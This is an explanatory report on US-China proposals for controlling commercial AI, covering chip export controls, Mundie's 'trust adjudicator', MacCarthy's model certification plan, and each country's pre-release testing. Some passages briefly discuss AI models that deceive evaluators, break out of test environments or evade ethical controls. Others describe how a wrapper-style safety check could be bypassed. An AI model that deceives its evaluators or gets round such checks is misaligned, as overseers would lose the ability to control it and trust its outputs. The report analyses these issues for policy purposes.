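# US-China Proposals for Controlling Commercial AI, and the Dispute over Sharing Technology

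## What a shared framework would cover and what stands in its way

Several authors have proposed that the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), agree on safety rules that an AI model, or a product containing AI, would have to meet before anyone could sell or use it in either country. These rules would form a commercial control framework, where "control" means rules on making, selling and using AI. Safety researchers also use the word for methods of containing a model they do not trust, which is a different subject.

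No such framework exists as of early December 2026, and the two governments have not agreed to share any technology. They have agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on an incident channel, a line by which each would alert the other to a serious AI incident, as China's state news agency announced in September in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). (American texts call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "AI".)

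Disagreement over sharing technology is a recurring obstacle. Beijing wants cooperation to include technology and an end to American export restrictions, but VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump does not want to share the American lead.

### What the rules would govern

The most direct target is the model itself, the trained program that answers questions, writes code or operates other software. The usual tool is pre-deployment evaluation, or testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that auditors test every model in three areas (cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control) and certify those that pass. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are harder to regulate because their makers may have no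 business presence where people use them. The scheme would therefore require distributors to make sure that a foreign open model is certified before hosting it. These distributors include cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers download software and models.

A framework could also cover products that contain AI, such as cars and medical devices, where the worry is as much about trade as about disasters. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman argued that if neither country can trust the other's AI-equipped goods, they will be left trading soybeans for soy sauce. That is an exaggeration, but the mechanism is plausible because a buyer cannot see what the software in a device will do, and the seller can change it after the sale.

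Finally, a shared framework would need to cover cloud access. A company that cannot buy powerful computers can rent time on someone else's, so rules that apply only to goods crossing a border leave much of the access to computing power uncontrolled.

A shared framework for commercial AI would differ from arms control, which limits the weapons that states hold and how they use them. The two countries already have some limited understandings of that kind. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the later understanding had nothing to do with competition, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A commercial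 framework would affect competition, because it would determine whose products reach which customers. But it would require less in one respect, since neither army would have to give anything up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

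The two countries also regulate AI differently at home. China has moved faster than the United States in adopting AI laws, including requirements for public chatbots, as Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* noted. The United States relies more on voluntary measures. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) described a federal risk-management framework that companies may follow or ignore, and a broader Biden order that Trump revoked. The Trump administration's pre-release testing framework does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

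A country acting alone can still regulate foreign models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* proposes that any model, including Chinese open-weight ones, pass safety assessments before entering the American market. An agreement would add a common test that both governments accept. Without one, Washington would write the test itself. A companion proposal, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, would have American standards start as voluntary guidance and later become binding conditions, and it concludes that on present evidence no Chinese model would come close to passing. That may well be right, but Beijing would find it hard to tell an American test that every Chinese product fails from an import ban.

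### How models, copies and chips fit together

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time, and training it takes an enormous amount of computation. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it that help determine its output for a given input) using a vast body of text and other data. This requires many thousands of the most advanced chips working together. A chip is generally smaller than a postage stamp and contains billions of components that store, move and process data, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

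A trained model is essentially a file of weights. Most American frontier companies keep that file secret and sell access to the model through an app or a programming interface. Chinese companies more often publish it. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights eleven days later. According to Just Security, anyone could then download the model for free, modify it, and run it on their own or rented machines.

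Keeping a model's weights secret protects it only in part, because other developers can still copy some of its abilities through distillation. They ask the model many questions and train their own model on the answers. US officials accused Moonshot of doing this with American models. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Beijing responds to such charges in general by saying that the United States wants to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly.

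A company can get a strong model by training one, downloading one or, to a limited extent, distilling one. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers or require a license for it. American controls mainly affect training. A chip shortage makes training slower and more expensive and limits how many customers a finished model can serve, but it doesn't stop companies from downloading a model that is already online.

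It is unclear how far the controls have held China back. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump-Xi + Mutually Assured Disruption + Boeing, Beef, and Beans*, Sebastian Mallaby cited an American government comparison that put Chinese models eight months behind, but he assumed the figure only for the sake of argument. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in remarks reported by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

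### The American chip controls since October 2022

*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out the core of the present system, which dates from 7 October 2022. The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began to require licences for sales to China of the most advanced computing chips, items meant for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The threshold for processors was the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and below (smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing), and memory chips had separate thresholds. Officials would apply a presumption of refusal to licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge those for multinationals' factories case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories, and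 the rules covered some goods that foreign companies made abroad.

The bureau justified these measures on military and human-rights grounds, citing weapons of mass destruction, faster battlefield decisions, and surveillance of citizens. Commercial AI was not the stated target, but a chip that trains a chatbot can also run a weapons simulation. American officials distrust any promise to keep commercial and military uses separate, because Chinese policy deliberately draws on commercial technology for military purposes.

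When the 2022 rules covered the A100 and H100, the leading AI chips of the American company Nvidia, it designed two substitutes for China, the A800 and H800, and slowed the connection between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 the bureau closed that gap by basing its limits on a chip's total processing performance and performance density, and Nvidia then designed a chip with further reduced performance, the H20. In December 2024 the bureau imposed China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and added 140 more entities to its Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive listed American goods.

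In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the widest rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that would also have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The Trump administration rescinded it within months.

Allied controls matter at least as much for chipmaking. The Netherlands blocks the Dutch company ASML from exporting its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, to China. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, this in principle prevents China from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre generations.

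Even so, Chinese buyers still have access to older chipmaking technology, joint research, open-source software, staff training and, under licence, some advanced chips. American sales of chipmaking equipment to China fell by more than a third, from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Washington has since loosened some rules and tightened others. In November 2026, the best Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, from the company's second tier.

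### Three grades of technology sharing

Technology sharing means passing AI know-how or goods to the other country. People who argue about it are often arguing about different things, such as a test, a model or a chip. These differ greatly in how much they add to the receiver's ability to build AI, so it helps to rank them on that basis.

The first grade is safety methods, such as a set of questions and tasks, with a scoring scheme, for testing whether a model would be of real use to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. A Chinese developer that received such a test from an American one would learn something about its own model without making it more capable. The American developer would benefit too, since a dangerous open-weight model can end up on anybody's computer. But a detailed list of questions shows which knowledge matters most to a weapon-maker, and a developer that has seen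 the questions can train its model to pass, so procedures and results are probably easier to share than full question sets. Bessent was referring to this grade when he said before the November summit, as The Straits Times reported, that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

The second grade covers models and research. Model weights are the clearest example. Whoever receives them gets a trained model without paying for the training. The recipient can adapt the model, remove its safeguards or use it to help build another, and the giver cannot take it back. The weights don't include the training data, the methods behind the model or the machines needed to make a successor, though published research can supply some of the methods. Much of this grade already moves from China to America without any agreement. ABC News noted that Chinese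 open models have become more popular with American companies.

An advanced chip belongs to the third grade, chips and chipmaking tools. It gives its owner the capacity to train and run any model, including models that the seller has never heard of and would not have approved. Chipmaking tools provide longer-lasting capacity, because chips age but a lithography machine can make new ones for years. Renting out access to chips is a milder form of sharing than selling them, since a cloud company can cut a customer off. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, examined a bill that would treat such remote access as an export and require cloud companies to check who their customers are. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips under a rule of its own, despite China's protest.

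Common safety rules in principle need only the first grade of sharing, because two countries can run the same test without trading models or chips. The Chinese demand for an end to export restrictions concerns the third grade, so even a sincere American offer to share tests does not meet it.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 talks are unofficial and bring together experts and former officials, who cannot commit their countries to anything but can try out ideas that may later reach governments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join the experts. Camp and Bachman, who wrote for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted more scientists and engineers in Track 2 and Track 1.5 talks because they can tell which problems have a technical solution.

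The first Track 1 meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The Geneva channel lapsed when the Trump administration took office.

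## Mundie's plan for a common safety check in every AI product

Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, has made one of the most ambitious proposals for controlling commercial AI. Thomas Friedman published it in his New York Times column in September 2025. Mundie had written a book on AI, *Genesis*, with Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and according to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI he co-chaired an unofficial dialogue on AI with China. He wants the US and China to put common software, which he calls a "trust adjudicator", in every AI product they build. It would check each action before the product carried it out and block any that broke the rules.

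Friedman describes the plan as arms control, but its premise is commercial. He expects AI to be in watches, toasters, cars and pacemakers, all collecting data, so that every product raises the worry American officials had about TikTok. He had made the same argument that March in Oman Observer's *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025), where he expected much of the trade between the two countries to stop. Mundie told Starling Insights, a publication on risk and governance, that a country whose only answer to a distrusted product is to ban it is on the way to autarky, an economy closed to foreign goods.

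This is too sweeping as a forecast for all trade, since Chinese open models are popular with American companies. The premise is more believable for cars and implants, where a fault can injure someone and the owner can't easily switch to another supplier.

### How the trust adjudicator would work

Mundie's first principle is that only AI can regulate AI. In Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), he traced the idea to conversations with people at OpenAI, where he had started working on long-term policy questions about six years earlier. A few of them saw no way to keep advanced AI aligned with human interests over the long term without using an AI to do it. He then spent about four years on a broader design. He thinks that examining models to decide whether they are good or bad will not be enough, and neither will human-written guidelines.

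The plan departs from pre-deployment evaluation, with decent reason. A test result goes out of date once the maker updates the software or the product learns something new. A check that runs every time the product acts avoids this problem. Mundie also doesn't want to leave the rules to developers. He complained to the podcast host Lynn Thoman, in *AI Will Transform the World*, that society so far relies on each developer's best effort.

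The check would go roughly like this:

1. A user asks for an action, or the product's AI decides on one.
2. The adjudicator compares the action with the written law of the host country, the country where the product is in use. Friedman's examples are theft, fraud, murder and identity theft, which every major economy forbids.
3. Where no written law applies, the adjudicator turns to "doxa", a term from ancient Greek philosophy for the beliefs that a community holds in common. Honesty, fairness and respect for human life are among the examples.
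4. If the action passes, the product carries it out. Otherwise nothing happens.

*Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*, a mailing-list post by Joly MacFie, relays a more technical description from an unnamed speaker, probably Mundie. In this version, the adjudicator is a "wrapper" around an existing AI. It receives the AI's inputs and proposed outputs, and adds a digital signature to the outputs it permits. Other machines can verify the signature, so a motor, a bank or a network could refuse any instruction without one. The rules would be kept in something like a giant wiki. Each country would appoint people to fill in its own page, without having to negotiate its contents, and the adjudicator would apply the page of the country where the AI was operating.

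The doxa step is much less settled than the legal one. In June 2025, *An Interview with Craig Mundie* (Mundie, 2025) described three layers: positive law (what a state has enacted), natural law (moral rules that supposedly hold whatever a state enacts) and doxa, which then meant cultural norms. By September, the plan no longer included natural law, and doxa meant a set of universal principles. The adjudicator needs a separate moral code for each country if doxa means cultural norms. If it means universal principles, someone has to decide what everyone believes, which no country's page in the wiki could settle.

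### The zone of trusted AI

Mundie would negotiate all this through three working groups, structured like the American and Soviet nuclear talks. A technical group would work out how to apply the trust evaluation across different models and platforms. A group of lawyers and regulators would draft the rules for adopting it within and between countries. A group of diplomats would bring in other governments, secure commitments from them in return, and find ways to protect members from countries that stayed out.

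Washington and Beijing would then announce what Friedman calls a "zone of trusted AI". Anyone who wanted to trade with the zone, connect to it or integrate with its AI systems would have to comply with its principles. In the Marketplace interview, Mundie said that a trust system would show who was willing to comply, and that governments could then put economic pressure on the rest. He claimed only that this might slow the spread of uncontrolled AI.

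The threat would probably work well on third countries, since few exporters could afford to lose both markets. It would work much less well between the two founders. If American inspectors caught Chinese manufacturers cheating, the available punishment would be to expel China, which would effectively end the zone.

Mundie has also suggested starting with industry and involving regulators later. In *Co-Evolution with AI*, a podcast episode subtitled "Industry First, Regulators Later", he and Daniel Faggella discussed how governance could grow out of commercial pressure and cooperation between companies in different countries. A manufacturer might add an adjudicator to its products because foreign hospitals wouldn't buy them otherwise. This seems easier to start than a treaty, although a company that adopts a check voluntarily can also drop it.

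### The experiment with 200 fables

Friedman offers only one experiment in support of the plan. About six months before the column appeared, Mundie and several colleagues trained a large language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it some basic moral reasoning. Friedman compares this to raising a child who knows nothing yet about legal codes. He thinks fables suit the purpose because they convey a complicated truth in a memorable story, such as the one about George Washington admitting that he cut down the cherry tree. Mundie called the experiment small but promising.

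This claim is hard to evaluate because Friedman doesn't name the countries or the model, or explain what the training consisted of. He also reports no test or score, so it is unclear what he means by "promise". The obvious experiment would be to ask the model the same moral questions before and after the training. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the fables added anything, since a large language model has very likely already seen the best-known ones and much commentary on them. It would also be useful to know whether the model could apply a moral to a case that looked nothing like the story, and whether it kept to its judgement when a user argued with it.

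Friedman doesn't list any cases where the two sets of fables gave different guidance, though such a list would be the most useful result for an agreement between two countries. Mundie told Marketplace that he and others had built prototypes of the technical scheme, but he also gave no details. He conceded to Thoman that "we don't currently have a solution for the trust question."

### A Chinese smart hip in an American patient

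Friedman's main example is a hip replacement. A surgeon tells a patient with a broken hip that the best artificial joint in the world is Chinese. It contains AI that constantly learns about the patient's body and uses the data to adjust their movements in real time. Friedman wouldn't accept the joint unless the United States and China had first agreed on a common ethical design for such devices.

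Suppose a patient with the AI-controlled hip steps off a kerb. The hip's AI issues a command to stiffen the joint, and the adjudicator has to approve or block it within a fraction of a second. Blocking the command could be dangerous, because the patient may fall if the joint doesn't respond mid-step. Somebody would have to define a safe fallback for each product, since a hip, a car and a chatbot would all need different ones.

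That night the hip tries to send a week of her walking data to its maker's servers in China. The plan handles this kind of case best. The adjudicator checks the American rules on medical data and blocks the transfer if they forbid it, wherever the maker is based.

A month later, the app that comes with the hip is about to exaggerate how fast she is recovering, to keep her spirits up. If no statute covers this, the adjudicator would have to weigh honesty against kindness, which may favour the message. Doctors and families in different places disagree about how bluntly to give a patient bad news. Friedman lists his principles without ranking them, so the adjudicator would need a further rule that nobody has written.

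The same hip raises four practical problems.

Each government would write its own rules, so American officials would decide what the hip may do in Ohio and could change their minds without asking Beijing. That part is sensible, but the two countries would build the adjudicator together, and anyone who can send it an update can reach every product that contains it. The adjudicator would be a connected AI component that a foreign rival had helped to make, and the plan is based on the premise that neither country will trust such components.

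A shared component at least gives both sides one thing to inspect instead of thousands. If it were a short list of fixed rules, engineers from both countries could read every line. But Mundie's first principle requires an AI capable enough to judge other AIs, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) states that no technical mechanism exists for verifying the integrity of an AI system. The adjudicator becomes harder to check as it is given more judgement, which looks like the most serious difficulty with the design.

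**Would inspection expose trade secrets?** As a wrapper, the adjudicator would receive the hip's sensor readings and proposed motor commands, but wouldn't need to read its algorithm. A large enough record of those readings and commands would still help a competitor imitate the product by distillation, so the manufacturer would care a lot about who kept the logs. Inspectors would also need the device's design and software to confirm that nothing could bypass the adjudicator and control the motor. Friedman's column doesn't address either problem.

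Under Mundie's plan, an AI product would follow the law of the place where it is operating. Neither country would have to adopt the other's laws, which avoids an endless negotiation. The rule is clear enough for a hip implant that stays in Ohio, but less clear if the patient flies to Shanghai, or if part of the software runs on a server in China while the implant is in America. If American law required the maker to keep the patient's records private and Chinese law required the maker to hand them over, both countries' pages of the wiki would apply to the same data, and the wiki has no rule for choosing between them.

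Following local law also fits badly with the plan's aim that AI serve human well-being. Friedman lists laws that everybody shares, but states also have laws on censorship and surveillance. An American chatbot in China would carry an adjudicator that enforced China's laws on both. Mundie warned in the Marketplace interview that authoritarian governments may welcome AI as a way to track their people.

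A patient probably couldn't remove the safety check from a sealed implant, though the maker might leave itself a way around it. A motor that physically cannot act on unsigned commands would be a reasonable defence. Little would stop someone from removing the check from an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the wrapper. Other systems could still reject the unsigned output, but that doesn't help when the user only wants information, such as instructions for an attack.

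### What the two countries would have to share

The adjudicator would mostly require sharing safety methods, the first grade of technology sharing. The two governments would exchange rules, test procedures and a specification for signing outputs. Neither would have to hand over a chip or a commercial model's weights, and the hip's maker could keep its algorithm.

The plan involves the second grade, models and research, if the adjudicator is itself a powerful model. An adjudicator that can recognise a disguised cyberattack would need to contain a lot of information about cyberattacks, and both countries would own a copy. They could limit this by building a weaker adjudicator, but it would miss more. The plan doesn't involve the third grade, so it offers Beijing no relief from the chip controls. *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin,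 makes a related complaint that one of Friedman's later columns called for cooperation while Washington was restricting chip exports to China. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but leaving out the chip controls is a large omission because the plan needs China's consent.

### Criticism, replies and the narrower proposal of 2026

Some of the best objections came before the column, at a colloquium in Oxford in January 2025. Benjamin Lang's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* records that Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience, asked how a machine that follows rules could respect human values without the senses and instincts through which people grasp them. Mundie replied that doxa could anchor the constraints. His reply identifies a source for the rules but doesn't explain how a machine would come to understand them.

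Summerfield also observed that AI's reliability has tended to lag behind its power. Mundie's general answer to complaints about AI's failings was that people tolerate high error rates in human drivers but demand perfection from machines. That is a fair point about driving, but it applies poorly to a common adjudicator, because a flaw in the adjudicator would appear in every product at once, whereas a human driver's mistake is limited to that driver.

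Philipp Koralus, who hosted the event, was wary of giving so much authority to a single AI. He argued that collective intelligence comes from many independent agents, and he preferred to give citizens personal AI advisers. Mundie answered that many developers would compete under his scheme, so a single AI was unlikely to dominate. He also accepted a place for open-source models, with technical controls to police them. Competition among developers doesn't really answer Koralus's objection if all of their products contain the same referee. The wiki of national rules partly answers it, at least between countries.

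According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, the cognitive scientist found no scientific evidence for the claims in Friedman's column about AI teaching itself languages or pursuing hidden agendas, and thought training data could explain his examples. She wants human-led regulation. If she is right, the argument that only AI can regulate AI loses much of its support. The commercial premise would still hold, because even an ordinary program can send a patient's data abroad.

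Friedman had admitted in the column that a shared framework might be impossible, either because machines could already evade ethical controls or because Americans were too divided to build one. He doesn't answer Mitchell or mention the adjudicator in his columns of spring 2026. The work had moved to Stanford, where he and Mundie spoke in January. Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026) describes the work as part of a new research initiative on trust in AI that involves several departments.

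The spring columns were prompted by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic released in April to only about 40 technology companies because it was so good at finding flaws in software. *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview* (Friedman, 2026) set out three steps from Mundie. First, governments and companies should restrict such models to responsible users. Second, they should use the time gained to give defensive tools to the operators of important infrastructure. Third, they should work with China and others to build protected spaces inside the main networks, where trusted companies and governments could run their critical services.

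These steps avoid the problem of a shared moral code, but they may involve more technology sharing than the adjudicator did. Attackers can also use a tool that finds flaws for repair, and Friedman doesn't say whether Chinese power companies and banks would receive it.

In May, a week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the proposal narrowed further. In The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), Mundie urged the two countries to cooperate against cyberattacks by AI agents, "if only on this narrow issue". Friedman wanted the two governments to work with seven companies, four American and three Chinese. This is much easier to defend than a safety check in every AI product, because each country could protect itself from criminals and terrorists without trusting the other's products.

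Even the smaller proposal had limited support in Washington. NonZero Newsletter, which supports cooperation, observed that the calls for it after Mythos came mainly from "old timers" like Friedman, while younger foreign-policy experts seemed uninterested. The Chinese response was warmer. On the website of the state newspaper Global Times, a commentator writing as 海风 (2026) agreed that out-of-control AI was a common enemy of both countries, but named supporters of Taiwanese independence as another.

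## MacCarthy's plan to certify AI models sold in either country

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, has proposed a simpler check than Mundie's. Auditors would test each AI model before it went on sale, and manufacturers wouldn't have to build anything into their products. He published the plan in Tech Policy Press on 14 July 2026, when he thought both governments were heading towards banning each other's models.

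A neutral technical body would set the standards on the risks of cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control. Cloud providers and download sites would have to refuse any foreign open-weight model that authorised auditors hadn't certified. China could adopt a similar regime or "piggy-back off the US system".

If China built its own certification regime, someone would have to decide whether an American host should accept a Chinese certificate. If it relied on the American one, Beijing would be letting a rival judge which models are safe. MacCarthy doesn't choose between these options, and he isn't quite consistent about neutrality, since hosts would check for "specific US safety certifications". A similar proposal that Just Security published in August handles this better, with a neutral international agency whose assessments all governments would accept and which China would be invited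 to help build. Testing would also continue after release, so that regulators could withdraw a certified model if a flaw was found.

That same month, MacCarthy (2026) made his plan tougher in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calling for compulsory reviews and a ban on any model that failed. He also wanted the US to make compliance a condition of entering its market, because that would give China a reason to cooperate.

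### How each country uses the other's models

American companies use Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and good enough. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and charged $15 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic charged $50 for its Fable model, and DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

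Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and the delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, according to a September Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

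The most-quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. Chinese models handled about 61% of its tokens in mid-2026, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and in October they took the top three places. MacCarthy cites an analyst's lower figure of more than a third, which covers only business use. None of these numbers measures the American market. OpenRouter's data don't include a bank that contracts directly with OpenAI, for example, or a startup that runs Qwen on its own servers.

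Downloads are even harder to track. Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, and about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on them. Developers needn't advertise a derivative's origin. Interconnected's *From Race to Co-opetition* gives the example of Deep Cogito, a startup that claimed to have the best open-weight language model by an American company, although it had made the model by adapting DeepSeek V3. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, which investigated American use of Chinese models for seven months, also found that much of this use is hard to track.

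American models reach China less openly. Beijing hasn't approved Anthropic's Claude for public use, and Anthropic blocks Chinese users on national-security grounds. Chinese engineers use it anyway through overseas proxies (go-between services that hide a user's location). Huang reported in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code* that their employers often help pay. MacCarthy thinks the Chinese authorities tolerated this until recently.

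A certificate would therefore protect Chinese companies' sales and American buyers much more than American companies' sales. It wouldn't oblige Anthropic to serve China or Beijing to admit Claude. This weakens the plan politically, because its main effect on the American companies with the most influence in Washington would be competition from certified Chinese models.

### Moves to close the trade

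The most abrupt restriction applied to American models. On 12 June 2026, only days after Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company in an unpublished letter that it would need an export licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use them. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

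MacCarthy attributes the order partly to suspicion that people in China could use the models to attack American infrastructure. He also points out that it weakened the American case against Chinese models, because other countries will be reluctant to give up Chinese AI if the American replacements might be withdrawn suddenly for undisclosed reasons. That seems right, and open-weight models are attractive to anyone with this worry because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy from abroad.

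A week after Fable's return, a vulnerability database affiliated with China's industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Versions released between April and June could send a user's location and identity to remote servers without consent. An Anthropic engineer had already acknowledged the tracking code, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. He said it was an experiment begun in March to catch unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation, and that the company was removing it. Anthropic also said it had never authorised users in China to use the tool (Chow 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*).

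MacCarthy took the warning as the start of a wider crackdown on American models, but the evidence is mixed. The database told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a clean one, which is ordinary advice about insecure software. Alibaba went further and banned its staff from using Claude Code at work, starting 10 July.

The US Defense Department and other agencies already kept Chinese models off government systems. In July, officials considered sanctions on Chinese labs, security warnings, and an executive order making American hosts liable for the Chinese models they carry, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. By November they had still not restricted Chinese AI companies and were discussing a milder idea, requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. On 20 November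 the chairmen of the two House committees went further, calling for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, and for their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

The general ban that MacCarthy expected hasn't happened. He may still be right about the direction of policy, because warnings and procurement rules can deter companies even without a ban.

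Beijing could also cut off the supply of Chinese models. Its draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover models that meet certain thresholds, including two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Companies could still sell access through websites and programming interfaces, but the controls would apply to installing a restricted model on machines abroad. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting the listed technologies, a requirement that ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes as unprecedented for a draft.

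DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed the registration within a week. An exporter has to state the recipient, destination, technology, purpose and estimated value. This is very different from certifying that a model is safe, and Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) stresses that registration doesn't authorise a model in any other country.

### What each country tests before release

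China has stricter AI rules than the United States, but they mostly concern content. Before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public, any company, domestic or foreign, must submit the model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets the state's content controls. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms.

China regulates frontier dangers much less strictly. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it advises developers to check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express. He also pointed to a gap in the binding rules, which apply when someone provides a service to the public. A company that only posts a model's weights may not clearly be doing that.

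American testing is closer to what MacCarthy wants but has less legal force. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI was among the first to sign one, and on 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release tests, as Carvao reported in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026). The Trump administration later added its own voluntary review. MacCarthy calls it voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses risks export controls, but he adds that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. A draft bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set minimum safeguards, but it was still an outline when its sponsor revised it on 19 November, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to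 China*.

Both countries' rules therefore have a gap for open-weight models, which are most of what they trade.

CAISI tests Chinese models on its own initiative, usually after their release. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 8 July, three weeks after that model's release. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in the eleven days between the model's launch and the posting of its weights. That interval would be a natural time to issue a certificate, although a serious audit might take longer.

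Neither country could accept the other's existing approval as a substitute for its own. A Chinese filing shows that a model satisfies the censors, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. An American test would give Beijing no information about political content. The standards also conflict, because the answers that got a model approved in Beijing could count against it in Washington. When CAISI examined DeepSeek's models in 2025, it counted how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists their higher rate among the failings.

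MacCarthy's list of three dangers avoids this conflict because it leaves politics out. Each government could keep its own content rules and still recognise a shared test result on cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control. The two governments would still have to agree on how to test models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same model.

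### How an auditor might judge Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters, in late October 2026. The company had noticed hacking material in two phases of training, one in which the model learned from text and another in which it was rewarded for completing tasks successfully. Moonshot removed the material from both phases but kept general programming. It then compared the model with a similar version trained with the hacking material left in, testing how well each could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The unrestricted version succeeded 90.5% of the time and K3.1 Pro 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

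For an auditor deciding whether to certify K3.1 Pro, the 9.5-point drop is good evidence that removing training data has an effect, but much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded four times out of five and did better than its predecessor. If its failures are partly due to chance, an attacker can run it again.

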